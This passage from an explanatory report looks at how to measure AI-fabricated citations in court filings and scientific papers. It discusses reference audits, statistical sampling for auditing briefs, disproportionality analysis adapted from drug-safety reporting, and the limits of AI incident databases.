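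Part of the evidence for this reading is a chart that combines the models' error rates with the cumulative number of recorded cases. A cumulative total can't fall, so it would have kept climbing through 2026 even though the quarterly counts declined. The rise from 1.23% to 6.57% is better evidence, but it is between two models in a series that improved a great deal overall.

The competing explanation is that models have improved since GPT-3.5, and recorded cases rose because more people used AI and more people checked citations. The 2025 figures fit this explanation better, since cases rose most steeply after the default model had become much more accurate. It explains late 2025 less well, because the default model had by then become worse at recalling citations.

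The two readings are partly compatible, because a judge can be right that the problem is growing even when a developer is right that the model has improved. Suppose AI-drafted filings triple, citations per filing rise by half, and the per-citation error rate falls by 62%. Those filings would still contain about 70% more fabricated citations (3 × 1.5 × 0.38), and there would be 4.5 times as many citations to check.

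The readings do lead to different predictions, though, as long as the predictions are about rates.

| What researchers could measure | If models are not improving | If use and detection explain the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate when late-2026 default models receive the same 92 requests | Around 6.57% or higher | Well below 6.57% |
| Share of AI-assisted filings with an invented case, after a check of every citation | Flat or rising since 2024 | Falling since 2024 |
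| Share of faulty filings from 2024 that nobody noticed at the time | Similar to 2026 | Much larger than in 2026 |

Repeating the 92 requests would be the easiest of these measurements, and running them with and without search would show how much of the improvement depends on search. Even a good result wouldn't show whether people draft real filings with those models or with cheaper ones. The other two measurements require someone to check filings that no opponent or judge has questioned.

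## What full audits and other reporting systems show

An audit checks every document in a defined set, whether or not anyone has complained about it. It therefore includes errors that nobody had noticed, and it can show what share of the documents contain errors. Researchers have audited scientific papers on a very large scale, because a source cited in a paper, like a case cited in a brief, either exists or doesn't.

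### Invented references in biomedical papers

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published an audit of biomedical papers as a letter in *The Lancet*. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that the team scanned 2.5 million papers published between January 1, 2023, and February 18, 2026. The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive.

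Many references in the archive have an identifier that links them to a database record. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the researchers' software retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference in the paper. It ran the mismatches through several filters to remove false alarms, then searched for the remaining references in four databases, including Google Scholar. The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if it was in none of the databases, and as an ordinary error if the cited work existed but had the wrong identifier.

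The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million they could verify. These were in 2,810 papers, and 91% of those papers had only one or two.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 (0.04%) | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 (0.22%) | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| January 1 to February 18, 2026 | 1 in 277 (0.36%) | 56.9 |

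The researchers used the same procedure for every year, so closer checking can't explain this rise, though it could explain part of the growth in recorded court cases. They wrote that the rise could have causes besides AI, since paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, may have become more active and the mix of journals in the archive may have changed.

The level of fabricated references is less certain than the trend. When the researchers checked references the software had flagged as fabricated, 91% were. According to Practical Neurology, they did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the software found. They also excluded references without a PubMed identifier. These probably included many fabricated references, because an invented paper has no record to link to.

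### A second audit with a much higher rate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from three preprint sites and a 10% sample of PubMed Central. They looked up each title in large academic indexes and tracked the share that had no match. Some titles had no match even before ChatGPT, because of misprints or obscure sources, so the researchers used that earlier share as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. They did not try to decide whether any particular reference was fake.

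By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 0.39% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science) and 1.91% on SSRN (social sciences and law).

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) presents the two audits together as evidence of the same problem. In both, the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, but their rates differ by a factor of about 27. The PubMed Central papers in the second audit had about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% means about 14 invented references per 100 papers. Topaz's rate for the end of 2025 was about half a reference per 100 papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 8,140 invented references entered PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz found in more than three years.

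If the higher figure is right, Topaz's software missed more than 95% of the invented references. But that figure could be too high if authors began citing more sources outside the indexes after 2022, because those citations would count as part of the excess. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound, because they ignored small differences in spelling and looked only for titles that don't exist. Even when the total number of references is known, the estimated rate of fabrication can be wrong.

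Neither rate measures how often AI models fabricate citations, because both denominators include papers that people wrote without AI. Invented references in science began their steepest rise in 2024, just as the rate of fabricated case citations in the ChatGPT drafting test fell sharply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came some time after ChatGPT's release because it was driven by newer tools that search the literature and generate citations automatically. If so, wider use added more invented references than any improvement in the models prevented, and the same could have happened in the courts.

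Conference papers show a similar rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) scanned every 2024 and 2025 paper from three conferences on computational linguistics, a field whose researchers build and study language models. Nearly 300 had at least one hallucinated citation, and half of those were from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, shows how much checking by hand can change the count of hallucinated references. The researchers started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers. Seven of the 30 were in a single paper. The researchers were deliberately cautious, so some of the other 434 may also be fake.

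### What readers and editors had missed

An audit can also measure how many errors readers had already exposed. When Topaz and colleagues finished theirs in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. A list of corrected and retracted papers would have included only about 45 of them, understating the problem by a factor of about 60.

Readers probably noticed more than 1.6% of the affected papers, because some may have complained to journals that had not yet responded. Many of the papers were also recent, so publishers had had little time to act. But the 2,810 are only the papers that the software found.

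If courts recorded the same 1.6% of faulty filings, the 1,492 US entries on Charlotin's list in October 2026 would represent about 93,000 faulty filings. Courts probably record a larger share, because a scientific paper has no opponent who benefits from discrediting it. Many of a paper's references are also incidental, while a case cited in a brief usually supports an argument that the other side has to answer. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Topaz said that a correction may be enough when one or two fabricated references are incidental to a paper's findings, but a judge is unlikely to see two invented cases as incidental.

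Zhao and colleagues expect the opposite. They argue that science is the best case for catching invented sources, because it has large indexes, strong citation norms and editorial review. They think errors in legal filings are probably more common and harder to detect. The point about indexes is not very convincing for American case law, because about 90% of the citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from old appeals briefs were on CourtListener, and Westlaw and Lexis cover more. The point about review is stronger, since nobody has to approve a pro se litigant's brief before it is filed.

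Scientific review doesn't remove many hallucinated references either. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. ArXiv's moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists, let through an estimated 78.8% of hallucinated references.

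Most of the 114 lawyer cases that Pfefferkorn analyzed for Stanford CIS came from solo and small practices, but she couldn't tell whether such practices file invented citations at a higher rate, because she had no data on how many filings they produce. Zhao and colleagues knew the total number of papers in their audit, and they found that people writing alone or in small teams had substantially higher rates of hallucinated references than larger teams. This makes it more plausible that small law practices also have a higher rate, though a law firm and a team of scientists divide their work differently.

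### How to audit court briefs

In *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings*, Ash (2026) asks what a careful audit of a thousand recent court documents would find. The estimates of fabricated citations discussed so far come from decisions, complaints or controlled tests, and none uses an error rate from a random sample of briefs.

Lawyers have graded briefs in bulk for other purposes. Moss (2024) studied several hundred summary judgment briefs in employment discrimination cases and found that most of the plaintiffs' briefs left out available case law that answered the defense's main arguments. Weak briefs lost more than twice as often as good ones. Checking the citations in a brief would not reveal that it left out relevant cases.

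An audit for invented citations would start with a complete list of briefs filed in certain courts over a set period, such as one quarter. RECAP, the public archive that Shah and Levy used, would be a poor substitute because it contains few pro se filings. The auditors would sample separately by court and by type of filer, then weight the results by each group's share of all briefs. Suppose they check 500 pro se briefs and 500 by lawyers, and find invented cases in ten of the pro se briefs (2%) and two of the lawyers' briefs (0.4%). If pro se litigants file 15% of all briefs, the overall rate is 0.64% (0.15 × 2% + 0.85 × 0.4%). The unweighted rate, 1.2%, would be almost twice as high.

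Software could check the citations first. Lissner (2024) introduced a free tool that extracts the citations from about 50 pages of text at a time and looks them up in a database of nearly ten million. The 68 faulty filings that Filevine checked had about 30 citations each, so 1,000 similar briefs would have about 30,000. If a tenth of them had no match in the free database, as in Liu and colleagues' old briefs, people would have to look up 3,000 citations by hand. If ten of the briefs had two invented cases each, only 20 of those 3,000 citations would be to invented cases.

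Some judges put this burden on the filer. In *Thornton v. Flathead County*, a Montana case on Charlotin's list, the court ordered the pro se filer to supply a hard copy of every authority cited.

The auditors should mix in briefs from before 2022 and hide the dates from the checkers. Invented cases should be extremely rare in the old briefs, so the number the checkers flag there would give an idea of how often they fail to find real cases. Old briefs also contain human misquotations and wrong page numbers, and the auditors would have to subtract the rates of these errors from the rates in recent briefs. They should therefore report each type of error separately. Two lawyers would need to grade misrepresentations independently, probably on a smaller sample of citations.

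Chance limits what such an audit can show. If 1% of briefs contain an invented case, a sample of 1,000 will have about ten. The standard error is:

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) ≈ 0.31%

The 95% interval is about two standard errors either side, or roughly 0.4% to 1.6%. This table gives the interval for larger samples.

| Briefs checked | Expected number with an invented case | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
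| 1,000 | 10 | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A thousand briefs would be enough to tell a rate of 1% from one of 5%, but not to follow a trend. The auditors would need about 4,700 briefs from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

They could also estimate the detection rate *d* directly by checking the dockets to see whether anyone had noticed the errors. With only ten faulty briefs, this estimate would be very rough. If opponents or judges had noticed four of them, the 95% interval for *d* would run from about 17% to 69%. They could narrow this interval by adding more briefs from the groups with the most errors.

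Even a large audit would measure only the errors left in filings after people have removed the ones they noticed. In the formula for recorded cases, this is *a* × *e* × *m*, the product of AI use (*a*), errors in drafts (*e*), and errors that filers miss (*m*). Dividing by *a* gives the error rate among AI-assisted filings, but *a* is hard to estimate.

AI use in state court filings is hard to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports that one AI detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same set of complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. If 1% of briefs contained an invented case, the rate among AI-assisted briefs would be 10% using the low estimate of AI use and about 1% using the high one.

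The Stanford researchers narrowed the range by calibrating detectors on filings from Charlotin's list, where AI use is fairly certain, and on filings from before ChatGPT. They estimate that people used AI to help draft more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara complaints they examined, compared with almost none in 2022. This method finds text that resembles the filings of people who were caught, most of whom had no lawyer, so it may miss AI drafts that a lawyer has carefully rewritten.

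### How drug regulators use voluntary reports

Drug regulators have long worked with data that have the same faults as the court record. In the United States, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. Most side effects are never reported, and news coverage of a drug can bring a burst of reports. The FDA's database also doesn't show how many people took the drug without side effects. The FDA therefore warns against using it to calculate how often a side effect occurs.

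Regulators instead look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug, a method called disproportionality analysis. If liver damage accounts for 6% of the reports about one drug and 2% of the reports about all others, that share is three times what would be expected. Regulators treat this as a reason to investigate rather than as proof that the drug damages the liver. They can investigate with, for example, medical records that also cover patients who had no side effects.

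The same method could show whether one type of citation error is unusually common with one kind of AI tool. This table uses the 117 US lawyer entries on Charlotin's list that name a tool, and assumes 35 of them involve products sold to lawyers. The split by type of error is invented.

| | Only false quotations or misrepresentations | At least one fabricated citation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal product | 14 | 21 | 35 |
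| Any other tool | 12 | 70 | 82 |

Entries without a fabricated citation make up 40% of the first row (14 / 35) and 14.6% of the second (12 / 82). The proportional reporting ratio is one share divided by the other:

40% / 14.6% ≈ 2.7

The ratio's 95% interval is about 1.4 to 5.3. A common screening rule requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic (which measures how far the counts are from those expected by chance) of at least 4. These counts would pass, with a chi-squared of about 9.

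A related measure, the reporting odds ratio, multiplies the diagonals:

(14 × 70) / (21 × 12) ≈ 3.9

The odds ratio helps show why the method can work without a denominator. Each count is the number of filings drafted with that kind of tool, times the rate of that type of error, times the chance that such an error gets past the filer and ends up on the list. The number of filings drafted with legal products is a factor in both 14 and 21. It cancels because one of these counts is in the top of the fraction and the other is in the bottom. The same happens for the other tools, so it doesn't matter that ChatGPT has far more users. It also doesn't matter if courts catch fabrications eight times as often as misrepresentations, as long as that ratio is the same for every tool.

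The method assumes that checking changes the mix of errors in the same way for each kind of tool. Suppose both kinds of tool produce the same mix, but legal products link each citation to the case, so their users are only a quarter as likely as users of other tools to miss an invented case, and equally likely to miss a misrepresentation. The odds ratio would then be 4, slightly more than in the example, even though the models were equally reliable.

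A high ratio doesn't show that a tool makes more errors either. For example, two products could each be used for 1,000 filings, with every error recorded. The first produces 40 filings with a fabrication and 10 with only a misrepresentation, while the second produces 5 and 10. Misrepresentations make up 20% of the first product's errors and 67% of the second's, a ratio of 3.3. But the second product misrepresents cases as often as the first and invents far fewer.

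Entries that name a tool may also be unrepresentative, because pro se entries name one less often. A table of all named tools would therefore mostly describe lawyers, and a difference between legal products and chatbots could partly reflect who uses them. Separate tables for lawyers and pro se litigants would reduce this problem, but each would have fewer entries. Repeat offenders could also distort the results, because one lawyer with four similar cases could produce an apparent pattern almost alone.

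With those precautions, the method could test whether *Farris* is typical of legal products. In that case, a draft from one such product contained false quotations and a misreported holding but no invented cases. Charlotin's entries already have fields for the tool and the type of error, so anyone with the full list could fill in the table with real counts.

### General AI incident databases

Several organizations collect reports of AI failures, from car crashes to fake videos. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news coverage, so the number of incidents it lists depends partly on what journalists choose to write about. Its editors reviewed more than 750 incidents in 2024 and concluded that some uncertainty in such reports is unavoidable. The people who know exactly what the system did often have no reason to publish it.

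Some entries don't establish that AI was involved. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal that the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on December 4, 2026. A brief cited two cases that do not exist. The lawyer could not explain the citations but said she had not used generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where they came from. It removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her for possible discipline.

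A tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents. Its summary correctly reported the lawyer's denial, but the column for the AI system listed "generative AI". Someone who only counted the values in that column would record an AI failure without learning that the cause was in doubt.
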